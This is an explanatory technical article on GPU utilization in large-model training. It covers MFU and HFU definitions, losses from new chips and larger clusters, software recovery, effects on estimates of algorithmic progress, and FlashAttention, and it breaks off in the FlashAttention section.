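# Hardware utilization in AI training and its effect on measures of algorithmic progress

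## What utilization measures and where it enters accounts of progress

Training a large language model is mostly arithmetic. Thousands of specialised processors, usually graphics processing units (GPUs) or Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), multiply large matrices for weeks. Manufacturers specify each processor's maximum arithmetic rate, but real runs fall well short of it because the processors also have to fetch data from memory, exchange results and restart after faults. Hardware utilization is the share of this maximum rate that a run turns into useful work. Large distributed runs typically reach 30–50%, according to *Estimation*, the methods page of Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of notable models.

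Researchers usually divide improvements in AI systems between compute (the amount of arithmetic used in training) and algorithmic progress (a fall in the arithmetic needed to reach a given level of performance). Gains in utilization are hard to classify this way. Engineers raise utilization by writing better software, which sounds like algorithmic progress, but the result is that the same chips do more arithmetic, which is compute.

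### The peak rate and the two ratios

A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one addition or multiplication of numbers that may have a fractional part. Peak FLOP/s is the highest rate of such operations that a chip's specification allows, and it is higher for formats that use fewer bits per number. In the 16-bit formats common in training, NVIDIA's A100 has a peak of 312 trillion operations per second (312 TFLOP/s), and its successor, the H100, has a peak of 989 TFLOP/s. Specification sheets also list a rate twice as high for matrices in which half the entries are zero in a regular pattern. Ordinary training does not use such matrices, so the lower, "dense" figure is the relevant one.

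The standard measure of utilization is model FLOP utilization (MFU). *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues, 2022) defines its numerator using the number of operations in one forward and one backward pass, regardless of implementation. In the forward pass the model computes its predictions, and in the backward pass the program works out how to adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that make it up. MFU is the number of operations divided by the time the two passes take, then divided by the combined peak rate of all the chips.

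The numerator comes from a rule of thumb that training takes about six operations per parameter per token (a token is a word or piece of a word). The forward pass takes about two of these, one multiplication and one addition, and the backward pass takes about four. For a sparse model, which uses only some of its parameters on any one token, the rule applies only to the active parameters. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for training infrastructure, follows this convention.

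With that rule, anyone can check a published figure. For *Mecellem Models* (2026), a project on Turkish legal language, the developers continued the training of a model with 1.7 billion parameters on 400 H100s. In the fastest phase they processed 7.35 million tokens per second. The calculation has four steps:

- Operations per token: 6 × 1.7 billion = 10.2 billion.
- Operations per second: 10.2 billion × 7.35 million ≈ 7.5 × 10¹⁶.
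- Combined peak: 400 × 989 trillion ≈ 4.0 × 10¹⁷ per second.
- MFU: 7.5 × 10¹⁶ / 4.0 × 10¹⁷ ≈ 19%.

The developers give medians of 20.3% to 20.7%. A small gap like this is normal, because the six-operation rule ignores attention, the step in which the model compares each token with earlier ones. The effect of that omission varies widely. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) gives a full count of 57.9 billion operations per token for a dense model of about 8 billion parameters reading 8,192 tokens at a time. Attention makes up 12.9 billion of those operations, or 22%. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an open model family, reports 41% MFU at 32 billion parameters and 43% at 7 billion. If the models were trained on H100s, the rule alone would give about 38% and 33%. Attention probably explains most of the difference, since it makes up a larger share of the operations in a small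 model. Two teams training at the same speed can therefore publish MFUs several points apart if only one of them counts attention.

Hardware FLOP utilization (HFU) has the same denominator as MFU, but its numerator includes every operation the chips execute. The two differ mainly because of recomputation. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, and storing them all often takes more memory than the chips have, so many programs discard them and recompute them later. Full recomputation repeats the forward pass, which raises the count from six operations per parameter to eight. This makes HFU a third higher than MFU, although the extra operations don't train the model any further.

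Korthikanti and colleagues at NVIDIA found a way to avoid most of this recomputation. For a 530-billion-parameter model trained on 2,240 A100s, it raised MFU from 42.1% to 54.2%. HFU would not have shown the gain. It would have been about 56% before the change, when recomputation added a third more operations, and about 55% afterwards, when almost no recomputation remained. The two labels also get mixed up in practice. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) describes a training job whose own software reported an MFU of 26% while a measure based on hardware counters gave 34%. The software's formula had left out recomputation. Once the engineers included it, the "MFU" rose to 33%, though by the definitions here that is an HFU.

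The denominator is also imperfect, because the specified peak is only roughly a ceiling. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports 558 TFLOP/s on each H100. That is 56% of the specified peak, but 70% of 794.5 TFLOP/s, one estimate of the best rate at which an H100 can multiply matrices in practice. Cheaper chips can fall short of their advertised rate or exceed it. In tests for *LLMQ* (2025), a large matrix multiplication reached about three quarters of the advertised rate on an NVIDIA L40S and 108% on a 5060Ti, a consumer card. A comparison of MFU across chips therefore reflects differences in how manufacturers rate their products as well as differences in software. The choice of number format can also change the ratio, as when developers train in 4-bit arithmetic and divide by the 16-bit peak.

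### Why chips fall short of the peak

Some of the shortfall arises inside a single chip. Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a program performs per byte it moves to or from memory. Multiplying two square matrices with n rows takes about 2n³ operations. With 16-bit numbers, reading the two matrices and writing the result moves 6n² bytes, so the intensity is about n/3. Adding the same matrices moves as many bytes but takes only n² operations, so its intensity is 1/6 at any size. A chip that can perform 300 operations in the time it needs to move one byte runs the multiplication at full speed only when n is at least 900, and its arithmetic units are idle for almost all of the addition.

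Text generation with a small model is a clear example of low arithmetic intensity. In *An Efficient vLLM-Based Inference Pipeline for Unified Audio Understanding and Generation* (2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter model had the highest token rate of the models tested on one H100 but an MFU of only 3.28%, because memory bandwidth ran out long before arithmetic capacity did. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) explains that the "GPU utilization" shown by monitoring tools can stay high while the chip waits for memory and MFU drops.

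The rest of the shortfall comes from spreading the work over many chips. Fernandez, Wehrstedt and colleagues (2024), in *Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training*, describe the main ways of doing so, which large runs usually combine:

- In data parallelism each chip, or group of chips, holds a copy of the model and processes different examples. The copies then pool the adjustments they have calculated.
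- Sharded data parallelism is a variant that saves memory. Each chip stores only a slice of the parameters and collects the others shortly before it needs them, which adds traffic.
- Tensor parallelism splits the matrices within a layer. Each chip computes a partial result, and the chips must combine these before the next layer can start.
- Pipeline parallelism places successive layers on different chips and passes small batches down the line. Chips stand idle while the line fills and empties.

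Sparse models add expert parallelism, which places a model's many sub-networks, or experts, on different chips. The model sends each token to a few experts, so tokens have to travel to other chips and back. Beam, an open-weight model from Reflection, has 256 experts and 501.3 billion parameters, of which 23.4 billion are active for any one token.

Each of these arrangements makes chips exchange data. The exchange adds little time if the chips can compute something else while it happens. Exposed communication is the part that does not overlap with computation, and the arithmetic units are idle during it. Small details can change how much communication is exposed. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), one kernel (a program that runs a single operation on the GPU) occupied so many of the chip's processing units that the kernels moving data could not run beside it. The engineers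 replaced it with another kernel for the same operation, which made each training step 10% shorter and raised utilization by 11% with the same chips and model.

### From utilization to effective compute

Four quantities fix the total arithmetic in a training run. In the form that Sevilla, Heim and colleagues use for estimating it:

training operations = chips × peak FLOP/s × time × utilization

The six-operation rule offers another way to calculate the same total: 6 × parameters × tokens. Epoch AI uses both methods. For ImageGPT, an image model that OpenAI trained for about 2,500 chip-days on V100s, Epoch multiplies the chip-time by a peak of 125 TFLOP/s and an assumed utilization of 30% to get 8.1 × 10²¹ operations. Epoch prefers to count operations when the parameters and the amount of data are public, because estimating from chip-time usually requires a guess about utilization.

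Beam's developers published enough to compare the two routes. Pretraining, the first stage, covered 23.8 trillion tokens, so the rule gives 6 × 23.4 billion × 23.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The run occupied 6,144 GPUs for 21.9 days, and at a peak of 2,250 TFLOP/s each they could have performed 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations. The ratio is 12.8%, but the *Beam Model Technical Report* gives an MFU of 21%.

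Both figures are correct, but they cover different periods. The 21% describes steady running. The job recovered from interruptions 103 times, and the median time for utilization to return to 90% of its plateau was 34 minutes. Averaged over all the steps the chips executed, MFU was 18%. Only 77% of the 21.9 days went into steps that survived into the final model, a share the developers call goodput. The rest went to restarting the system, repeating lost steps or serving other purposes. Multiplying 18% by 77% gives 13.9%, reasonably close to 12.8% given rounded inputs. In the identity, then, "time" and "utilization" have to cover the same period, but a published MFU often covers only steady running.

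The other half of the accounting concerns what the operations achieve. Researchers measure algorithmic progress as a fall in the operations a model needs to reach a fixed level of performance, whether that comes from a better architecture, a better training method or better data. Operation efficiency is the factor by which the requirement falls. A newsletter post from Epoch AI gives the usual way to combine the two:

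effective compute = training operations × operation efficiency

The first term already includes utilization. Suppose a laboratory rewrites its software and raises utilization from 30% to 40%, so that it performs a third more operations on the same chips in the same number of weeks. Suppose a rival keeps utilization at 30% but finds a training method that needs only three quarters as many operations for the same result. Effective compute rises by a third in both cases, and the resulting models may be equally good. But in a study that plots performance against operations, the first laboratory's model lies further along the old curve and looks like the product of a larger budget. Only the rival's gain counts as algorithmic progress, because it shifts the curve.

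The first laboratory could also perform the same number of operations as before and finish in three quarters of the time. Neither term would then change, and the improvement would only lower the cost. Performing a third more operations per chip-hour saves as much money as needing a quarter fewer operations. A developer may well call either one a "compute multiplier", and an outsider who multiplies that figure by the growth in compute can count the same gain twice.

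A change in utilization never appears as algorithmic progress when operations are counted accurately, but it can when they are estimated. An analyst who knew only Beam's chips and dates, and assumed a typical utilization of 40%, would put its training compute about three times too high. Beam would then look three times less efficient in its use of operations than it was, compared with other models of equal performance. If utilization improves over the years while the analyst keeps assuming the old value, the analyst underestimates compute and mistakes part of the gain for better algorithms. Epoch AI looked for such a trend when it broke down the growth of compute in frontier models since 2018. It found weak evidence that utilization had risen, and left utilization out of its main analysis because the data were poor and the effect small.

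### Separating loss from recovery

A small net change is compatible with a lot of work. Let U(h, s) be the utilization of hardware h running software s, where "hardware" covers both the type of chip and the size of the cluster. When a developer moves from old hardware and software (h₀, s₀) to new (h₁, s₁), the change in utilization splits into two factors:

U(h₁, s₁) / U(h₀, s₀) = [U(h₁, s₀) / U(h₀, s₀)] × [U(h₁, s₁) / U(h₁, s₀)]

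The first bracket is the loss at fixed software, which is the change in utilization when the old programs run on the new machine. The second is the software recovery, which is the utilization that new programs then add on that machine. Published figures normally contain only the left-hand side. A hypothetical example shows how much that leaves undetermined.

| Old hardware, old software | New hardware, old software | New hardware, new software | Loss × recovery | Net change |
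|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 50% | 0.60 × 1.67 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 1.00 × 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 30% | 40% | 0.60 × 1.33 | 0.80 |

An outside observer cannot distinguish the first two rows. If the new chips have three times the peak rate, both developers end up with three times the operations per second. In the second row, the whole increase came from the chips. In the first, the chips would have delivered only 1.8 times as many operations per second without new software. The third developer's utilization fell by a fifth, so a reader of the published figures might suspect poor engineering. In fact, new software raised throughput on the new machine by a third.

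The middle column is the hardest to fill because few developers will pay for a large run with outdated software just to measure its performance, and sometimes the old program does not work on the new chips. When Reflection moved to Blackwell, the NVIDIA generation after the H100, its engineers found that an attention kernel gave incorrect results for the dimensions they had been using, so they changed the model's design. The split also depends on the order of the steps. If the new software would have raised utilization on the old machine from 50% to 60%, one could attribute a factor of 1.2 to software first and then a factor of 0.83 to hardware, with the same total. Measuring recovery on the new machine, as the formula does, shows what the developer would have lost by keeping the old software, but it includes improvements that would have helped on the old machine too.

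*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Steven Byrnes, February 2026) raised the possibility that the first row describes the whole industry. Byrnes's impression was that keeping utilization high takes a great deal of work as chips get faster and developers divide training among more of them. He compared this to the Red Queen in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to run as fast as she can to stay in place. If a company's utilization stayed about the same over the past year while its models grew, an observer would credit it with rapid growth in compute and no algorithmic progress, and would miss the engineering that kept utilization steady. Byrnes wrote as an outsider who had never trained a large model, and the essay does not measure the loss of utilization that this engineering prevents.

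He also pointed out that such work has a ceiling, since utilization cannot exceed 100%. On a fixed machine that starts at 40% utilization, software can add at most a factor of 2.5. Software can keep recovering utilization only if new hardware or larger clusters keep lowering it. Four successive moves like the one in the table's first row would each leave utilization at 50%, but the recoveries would multiply to a factor of nearly eight. If the losses are small, as in the second row, utilization would also stay flat, but software would have recovered almost nothing. Telling these two situations apart requires cases in which someone ran the same software on two machines, or two versions of the software on one machine.

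## The same model on faster GPUs and on more of them

Fernandez and colleagues, at Meta and Carnegie Mellon University, made the most direct measurements of lost utilization. They ran the same training programs on A100s and H100s and on clusters of very different sizes. Their models followed the design of Llama 2, Meta's family of open-weight language models, and had 1, 7, 13 or 70 billion parameters. Most experiments used the 7-billion-parameter model.

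The GPUs were in servers called nodes, with eight GPUs in each. They exchanged data within a node over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast short-range connection, and between nodes over InfiniBand, a slower network. All the runs used sharded data parallelism, and many added tensor or pipeline parallelism. The main experiments covered 1 to 32 nodes, and the largest used 256 nodes, or 2,048 GPUs. Each measurement lasted only 60 training steps, and the team discarded the first 10, so the results apply to steady running without restarts.

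### From the A100 to the H100

When the model and data were divided among the GPUs in the fastest way for each chip, utilization was 59.67% on A100s and 40.77% on H100s, a relative fall of 32%. The H100's peak throughput is 3.17 times the A100's, but because of the lower utilization, it trained the model only 3.17 × 0.68 ≈ 2.2 times as fast.

Utilization on the H100 was 0.68 times that on the A100, which is close to the loss from changing the chip with the software held fixed. The team chose the layout again for each chip, but keeping the A100's layout on the H100 could only have made the loss larger or left it the same. If an estimate of training operations assumed the A100's utilization for an H100 run like this one, it would be 46% too high.

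Fernandez and colleagues attribute the fall to exposed communication, which rose by 12.83%. Between the two generations, arithmetic speed increased more than the bandwidth available to supply data. Memory bandwidth rose by a factor of 1.7, NVLink bandwidth by 1.5 and InfiniBand bandwidth by 2. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* concludes from the same imbalance that the largest efficient training run is smaller on H100s than on A100s.

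A rough calculation shows whether an imbalance of this size could account for the fall. Let one training step on the A100 take one unit of time. At 59.67% utilization, the required arithmetic would fill 0.597 of the step if it ran at the peak rate, and everything else fills the other 0.403. Now suppose that on the H100 the first part speeds up with the peak and the second part speeds up only with NVLink:

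- Required arithmetic: 0.597 / 3.17 = 0.188.
- Everything else: 0.403 / 1.5 = 0.269.
- New step time: 0.188 + 0.269 = 0.457, which makes the step 2.2 times as fast.
- Predicted utilization: 0.188 / 0.457 ≈ 41%.

The prediction is within half a percentage point of the measurement. This agreement is suggestive, but it depends heavily on the choice of 1.5 as the speedup for the rest of the step. Predicted utilization would be 44% if the rest had sped up as much as memory bandwidth, 48% if it had sped up as much as InfiniBand, and 32% if it had not sped up at all. The rest of the step includes several kinds of delay, and the published figures don't show that they all speed up in line with NVLink.

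The calculation also leaves out two effects that work in opposite directions. Matrix multiplications never quite reach the specified peak, so part of the 0.403 is slow arithmetic, which a faster chip would shorten by a factor of more than 1.5. But some transfers that finished in the background on the A100 will take longer than the shorter computation on the H100 and add to the total time. These errors may have cancelled. A proper test would need the time spent on each kind of work on both chips.

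Utilization can also rise on a newer chip. Fernandez and colleagues ran the 7-billion-parameter model on V100s, the generation before the A100, and found lower utilization than on A100s. From the V100 to the A100, peak throughput grew by a factor of 2.5, while NVLink and InfiniBand bandwidth doubled and memory bandwidth grew by a factor of 2.2. Because bandwidth grew less than peak throughput, the hardware alone would suggest a small fall in utilization, but the V100 lacked some of the optimized kernels available for the A100. The change in utilization therefore depends partly on how well the software was tuned for the older chip. Attention kernels, the subject of the next section, are a large part of that tuning.

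### More GPUs with the same work for each

Engineers can enlarge a cluster in two ways. In weak scaling, each GPU keeps the same amount of work, so the batch (the examples the model processes before each parameter update) grows with the cluster. In strong scaling, the total batch stays fixed, so each GPU gets a smaller share.

To test weak scaling, Fernandez and colleagues gave every H100 two sequences of text per step and trained the 7-billion-parameter model with sharded data parallelism alone. Between 128 and 2,048 GPUs, throughput per GPU fell by 37%, so sixteen times as many GPUs did only ten times as much work per second. Power draw per GPU fell only from 658 watts to 620, even though each GPU spent far more time waiting, so the energy used per token rose by about half.

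Each GPU had the same arithmetic to do at both sizes, so the lost time must lie in communication. The GPUs collect the missing slices of each layer's parameters through an operation called AllGather. NVIDIA's communication library, NCCL, traditionally arranges the GPUs in a ring for this. Each GPU sends its slice to its neighbour, then passes on the slice it has just received, and so on until every slice has gone round. With k GPUs this takes k − 1 steps, as *Demystifying NCCL* (2025) sets out. If the layer occupies M bytes, each link carries b bytes per second and every step has a fixed delay a, then roughly

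time = (k − 1) × a + [(k − 1) / k] × M / b

The first term grows in proportion to the number of GPUs, while the second hardly changes because each GPU has to receive nearly the whole layer regardless of cluster size. A layer of 200 million parameters, about the size of one in a 7-billion-parameter model, takes up 400 megabytes. On 128 GPUs, the ring takes 127 steps, and each GPU receives about 3 megabytes per step. On 2,048 GPUs, it takes 2,047 steps of 0.2 megabytes, so the fixed delays take up much more of the time. *The Big Send-off* (2025) reports that AllGather scaled extremely poorly on two supercomputers, one using NCCL and the other the equivalent library for AMD chips, and attributes this to the same sequence of messages.

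Other operations scale better than the ring. AllReduce, which adds up numbers from all the GPUs and gives each one the total, can use a tree, in which the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of k. Ordinary data parallelism relies on AllReduce, and the usual advice to add data-parallel copies freely came from experience with it. Sharding saves memory but requires ring communication.

Software can also reduce the number of network steps below what the ring needs. *PAT* (Jeaugey, 2025) describes an NVIDIA algorithm that performs AllGather in a logarithmic number of steps when there is little data. In the last step of earlier logarithmic methods, every GPU sends half of the data to its most distant partner, which congests large networks. PAT makes the long-distance transfers first, while there is little to send. As the data outgrow its buffers, the number of steps rises towards the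 ring's. Its first release, in NCCL 2.23, worked only with one GPU per node, so it could not help clusters with eight GPUs per node.

Utilization falls faster under strong scaling, where the total batch stays fixed as GPUs are added, because each GPU has less computation to hide transfers behind. Fernandez and colleagues found that utilization under strong scaling fell from 40% on 2 nodes to under 15% on 32 nodes. The larger cluster had sixteen times as many GPUs but was less than six times as fast. Developers who want to finish a given run sooner face this trade-off once they can't enlarge the batch further, a limit discussed in a later section.

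In these experiments, utilization fell as the models grew from 1 to 70 billion parameters. Larger models have more arithmetic to overlap with transfers, but the GPUs also have more parameters to collect. Longer sequences raised utilization because they add arithmetic without adding parameters, but sequence length also affects what the model learns, so engineers can't set it for speed alone.

### What a better layout recovers

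Most of the weak-scaling loss was avoidable. At 2,048 GPUs, adding tensor parallelism raised throughput by 52.6%, while each GPU drew only about 30 watts more. When each layer's matrices are split across groups of two or four GPUs, the rings that collect parameters contain only a half or a quarter as many GPUs. Tensor parallelism adds other traffic, but that traffic uses the fast NVLink connections as long as each group fits inside one node.

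The settings appear to match those of the 37% loss: the same 7-billion-parameter model, the same two sequences per GPU and the same 256 nodes. The two factors can then be multiplied:

0.628 (loss from 128 to 2,048 GPUs) × 1.526 (recovery from tensor parallelism) ≈ 0.96

With the better layout, a cluster sixteen times larger kept about 96% of the smaller cluster's speed per GPU, whereas the old layout would have kept only 63%. This is a small-scale version of what Byrnes suspected about the industry. The 96% is probably somewhat too high, because the 128-GPU baseline used no tensor parallelism. If the better layout would have sped up the smaller cluster too, comparing the best layout at each size would show a larger net fall. Researchers had published tensor parallelism by 2019, and the recovery here came from using it where standard advice said to avoid it. This gain counts as compute, as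 does any gain in utilization.

A second set of measurements suggests that a well-chosen layout can keep weak-scaling losses very small. Patel and Nishball (2025), in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*, report runs of NVIDIA's Megatron software on one of the company's H100 clusters. For a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters, 16-bit utilization was 54.5% on 64 GPUs and 53.7% on 2,048. 8-bit utilization fell more, from 38.1% to 35.5%. For the 405-billion-parameter model, utilization stayed near 54% in 16-bit and 43% in 8-bit from 576 to 2,304 GPUs. The 70-billion-parameter runs divided each copy of the model among 16 GPUs, so 2,048 GPUs held only 128 copies. The 37% loss is therefore specific to sharding a small model across every GPU at once and does not apply to large runs in general.

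Patel and Nishball found that software improvements alone raised H100 utilization on GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model, from 34% to 54% during 2024. The 41% that Fernandez and colleagues measured on the H100 may therefore be low partly because the GPU's software was still new. Their setup differed too much from NVIDIA's to determine how much of the gap to the A100 later closed.

### Blackwell and the 72-GPU rack

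In theory, utilization should have fallen much less with NVIDIA's next generation, Blackwell. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the B200, a Blackwell GPU, a 16-bit peak of 2,250 TFLOP/s, which is 2.3 times the H100's. NVLink bandwidth doubled, and memory bandwidth rose by a factor of 2.4. Starting from 41% utilization, the two-part calculation gives 38% if the rest of the step speeds up as much as NVLink did and 42% if it speeds up as much as memory did.

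The larger change was in how many GPUs share the fast network. B200s come in nodes of eight, like H100s, but the GB200 NVL72 connects 72 Blackwell GPUs through NVLink in a single rack. *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026) reports that in its successor, the GB300 NVL72, each GPU links to all 18 switch chips. Any two GPUs in the rack can therefore communicate at up to 1.8 terabytes per second. Fernandez and colleagues had expected such larger nodes to relieve the communication bottleneck.

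Published peaks for these racks differ slightly. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) lists 162,000 TFLOP/s in 16-bit for a GB200 rack, or 2,250 per GPU. The GB300 description gives 360,000 per rack, which looks like the rating for matrices that are half zeros. Halving it gives 2,500 per GPU, which sources also give for the GB200. The table below uses a range of 2,250 to 2,500 for the GB200 and treats every chip's 8-bit peak as twice its 16-bit peak. The speeds, in TFLOP/s per GPU, come from NVIDIA's *Performance Summary Archive* and its report *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026). Llama 3 70B is a dense model and the others are sparse.

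| Model and format | H100 | B200, 8-GPU nodes | GB200, 72-GPU racks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, 8-bit | 736 (37%) | – | 1,956 (39–43%) |
| Qwen3-235B, 16-bit | 320 (32%) | – | 750 (30–33%) |
| GPT-OSS 120B, 16-bit | 163 (16%) | 373 (17%) | 428 (17–19%) |
| DeepSeek-V3, 8-bit | 368 (19%) | 725 (16%) | 1,048 (21–23%) |

Utilization on the GB200 was about the same as on the H100 or somewhat higher, so it did not drop again as it had from the A100 to the H100. Each row compares runs on the same number of GPUs, except for DeepSeek-V3, where the H100 run used 1,024 and the others used 256. The larger number may have slightly lowered the H100's utilization.

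DeepSeek-V3 is also the model for which the rack matters most. Its 256 experts require little arithmetic per token but a lot of traffic, and NVIDIA's engineers spread them over 64 GPUs. On H100s, those GPUs span eight nodes. With the standard method of sending tokens to their experts, this traffic would take nearly half of each step, according to the Megatron Core report. The engineers cut the time with a faster communication program and ran most of the remaining communication during computation. This overlap takes extra memory, which they freed by training in 8-bit. On the GB200, all 64 GPUs fit in one rack, and the overlap was no longer needed. The bottleneck moved to the host processor, which couldn't issue instructions to the GPUs fast enough, so the engineers recorded sequences of instructions that the GPUs could replay without waiting.

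Comparing the two Blackwell systems helps to isolate the effect of the network. In the same software release, NVIDIA lists 725 TFLOP/s per GPU for DeepSeek-V3 on B200s and 1,046 on GB200s, a ratio of 1.44. For Qwen3-30B, a smaller sparse model that ran on just eight GPUs, it lists 614 on B200s and 607 on GB200s, so the processors seem to be about equally fast when the larger network isn't a factor. In 8-GPU nodes, the B200 had lower utilization on DeepSeek-V3 than the slower H100, 16% against 19%, but the GB200's rack-scale network more than made up the difference. That part of the recovery came from hardware, though it took new software to exploit it.

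Low utilization can result from a weak system or a poor setup, and readers can't always tell which from the number alone. In NVIDIA's release of February 2026, GPT-OSS 120B reached only 219 TFLOP/s per B200, less than 10% utilization. A revision of that release gave 373 TFLOP/s on the same number of GPUs with the same batch. The only listed setting that changed was the number of GPUs the experts were spread across, which went from 64 to the 8 within a node. On GB200s, where 64-way spreading stays inside the rack, the speed was 428 TFLOP/s in both versions. An outsider would have concluded from the earlier figures that utilization fell by 41% between the H100 and the B200, and from the later ones that it hadn't fallen at all. The layout may not be the whole cause, since an older release reached just 223 TFLOP/s with the experts on 8 GPUs and a smaller batch.

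The H100 can look worse than it is for the same reason. On Qwen3-235B, NVIDIA lists 238 TFLOP/s per H100 in 8-bit, well below the 320 it reached in 16-bit. The GB200 is 3.4 times as fast as the H100 in an 8-bit comparison in that release, but 2.3 times as fast in the table's 16-bit figures. The 16-bit ratio almost exactly matches the rise in peak speed, and it is the more believable guide to the hardware because it does not depend on an 8-bit setup that slowed the H100 down.

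### Blackwell as its software matured

The early results were weaker. NVIDIA reported that in MLPerf, an industry benchmark that times training to a fixed quality, the first B200 submission for pretraining a language model was 2.0 times as fast per GPU as the H100. That was less than the 2.3-fold rise in peak throughput and implies that utilization was about 12% lower. For a later submission with 512 GPUs, NVIDIA put the GB200 at 2.2 times the speed of the H100 generation on Llama 3.1 405B. It later reported a ratio of 3.2, but that compared 4-bit training on the new system with 8-bit training on the old one, so it also reflects the change in number format.

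In NVIDIA's own tables for Llama 3 70B on 64 GPUs with 8-bit arithmetic, the GB200 was 2.5 times as fast as the H100 in September 2025 and 2.7 times as fast in the revised release of February 2026. The H100 gained only 1% over those months, from 727 to 736 TFLOP/s, while the GB200 gained 9%. NVIDIA doubled the batch size for both in that time, which may account for some of the gain.

The GB200 continued to improve on DeepSeek-V3. NVIDIA's *Performance Summary* for June 2026 lists 1,280 TFLOP/s per GPU, 22% more than the revised February release, with the same number of GPUs, batch size and layout. Utilization rose from 21–23% to 26–28%. Over the same period, the GB300 rose from 1,219 to 1,640 TFLOP/s, which is from 24% to 33% of a 5,000 TFLOP/s peak. Dividing the June figures by the H100's March figure of 368 TFLOP/s would attribute the gains from several months of software work to the new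 hardware, and some of that work might have sped up the H100 too.

NVIDIA announced a record of 1,648 TFLOP/s per GPU for DeepSeek-V3 on the GB300 and compared it with 606 in "earlier" GB200 results. It described the difference as roughly a threefold gain in a single generation, though the ratio is 2.7. By June the GB200 had reached 1,280, or 2.1 times the earlier figure, and in that month's release the GB300 was only 1.28 times as fast as the GB200. If the 606 came from a comparable setup, most of the supposed gain between generations came from software that also ran on the GB200.

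Other programs started from a much lower level. NVIDIA reports that the GB300's speed on DeepSeek-V3 with JAX, Google's framework for numerical computing, rose nearly tenfold in six months, to 1,025 TFLOP/s. It must have started at a little over 100 TFLOP/s, about 4% of even the 16-bit peak. That is the closest published figure to the loss from running unchanged software on these racks, but it is probably an overestimate, because an early port can be slow for reasons unrelated to the balance of the hardware.

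Nearly all the Blackwell figures come from the manufacturer, and the sparse-model benchmarks force tokens to be spread evenly among the experts, which real training does not. Still, Reflection's 21% for Beam on B300s, in the steady phase described earlier, is in the same range. In August 2025, Patel and Nishball wrote that nobody had yet completed a large training run on GB200 racks, partly because the copper connections between the GPUs kept failing. They estimated that a GB200 costs about 1.6 times as much to own per GPU as an H100. If it were 2.5 times as fast in steady running, it could have some downtime and still be the less expensive way to train, but the benchmark figures don't include downtime.

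## Attention programs rewritten for each GPU generation

Of all the parts of a training program, the attention kernel has the published figures that best separate the utilization lost on a new GPU from the utilization regained by rewriting the code. Since 2022, Tri Dao and changing groups of co-authors have released four versions of FlashAttention, a widely used attention kernel. Their papers report its utilization on the A100, the H100 and the B200, including the low utilization of version 2 on the H100. The benchmarks use a single GPU, so utilization is limited by traffic between the chip and its memory and by a few kinds of arithmetic that the chip performs slowly, and not by the network.

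### The balance point of a chip

Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues (2024), in *FlashAttention-3*, give the H100 a 16-bit peak of 989 TFLOP/s, twice that in 8-bit, and a memory bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second. A multiply-add counts as two operations, so the point at which 8-bit arithmetic and memory take equally long follows in three steps:

- Arithmetic: 2 × 989 / 2 = 989 trillion multiply-adds per second.
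- Balance: 989 / 3.35 ≈ 295 multiply-adds per byte.
- Square matrices with n rows: n/3 multiply-adds per byte, so n ≈ 886.

Rounding the 16-bit peak to 1,000 TFLOP/s gives 299 and 896. The matrix size is the same in 16-bit because the chip computes half as fast and each number takes up twice as many bytes.

Matrices in attention are far from square. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) calculate in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* that multiplying an I × K matrix by a K × J matrix takes IJK multiply-adds and moves IK + KJ + IJ numbers, provided each number moves only once. In attention, I and J are the length of the text, while K is typically 64 or 128. The chip therefore performs at most K multiply-adds per number moved, however long the text is. With 8-bit numbers, that is at most 128 per byte, less than half of what an H100 needs to keep its arithmetic units busy.

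The table gives the balance in 16-bit operations per byte. The A100 figures come from *FlashAttention-2* (Dao, 2023), and the H200 and B200 figures come from SemiAnalysis' *B200 NVFP4 vs H200 FP8 on GLM-5*.

| GPU | 16-bit peak (TFLOP/s) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Operations per byte at balance | Rows of a square matrix at balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (80 GB) | 312 | 2.0 | 156 | 468 |
| H100 | 989 | 3.35 | 295 | 886 |
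| H200 | 989 | 4.8 | 206 | 618 |
| B200 | 2,250 | 8.0 | 281 | 844 |

The ratio of peak compute to memory bandwidth nearly doubled from the A100 to the H100. The B200's ratio is about 5% lower than the H100's but higher than that of the H200, which has the same peak compute as the H100 and faster memory. If old attention kernels perform poorly on a B200, the cause must therefore be something else, and most of it is inside the chip.

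### How FlashAttention avoids the large matrix

For each token, an attention layer computes a query, a key and a value, each a list of d numbers. Stacked up for N tokens, these lists form the matrices Q, K and V. The layer then performs three operations:

- S = QKᵀ gives a score for every pair of tokens.
- P = softmax(S) turns each row of scores into weights that add up to one, by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the row's sum.
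- O = PV uses the weights to average the values.

A layer does this many times in parallel, in separate "heads".

A standard program writes S to memory, reads it back for the softmax, then writes P and reads that back too. For 8,192 tokens, S has 67 million entries per head and takes up 134 megabytes in 16-bit, while Q takes up only 2 megabytes if d is 128. The A100 has much faster memory on the chip itself, about 19 terabytes per second, but S does not fit there because each of the 108 multiprocessors (the units that run a kernel's pieces side by side) has only 192 kilobytes of it.

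The first version, which Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *FlashAttention*, describe, never stores S or P in main memory. It combines three techniques, all of them older than FlashAttention:

1. **Tiling.** The kernel cuts Q, K and V into blocks, loads a few blocks into on-chip memory and computes only the corresponding small square of S.
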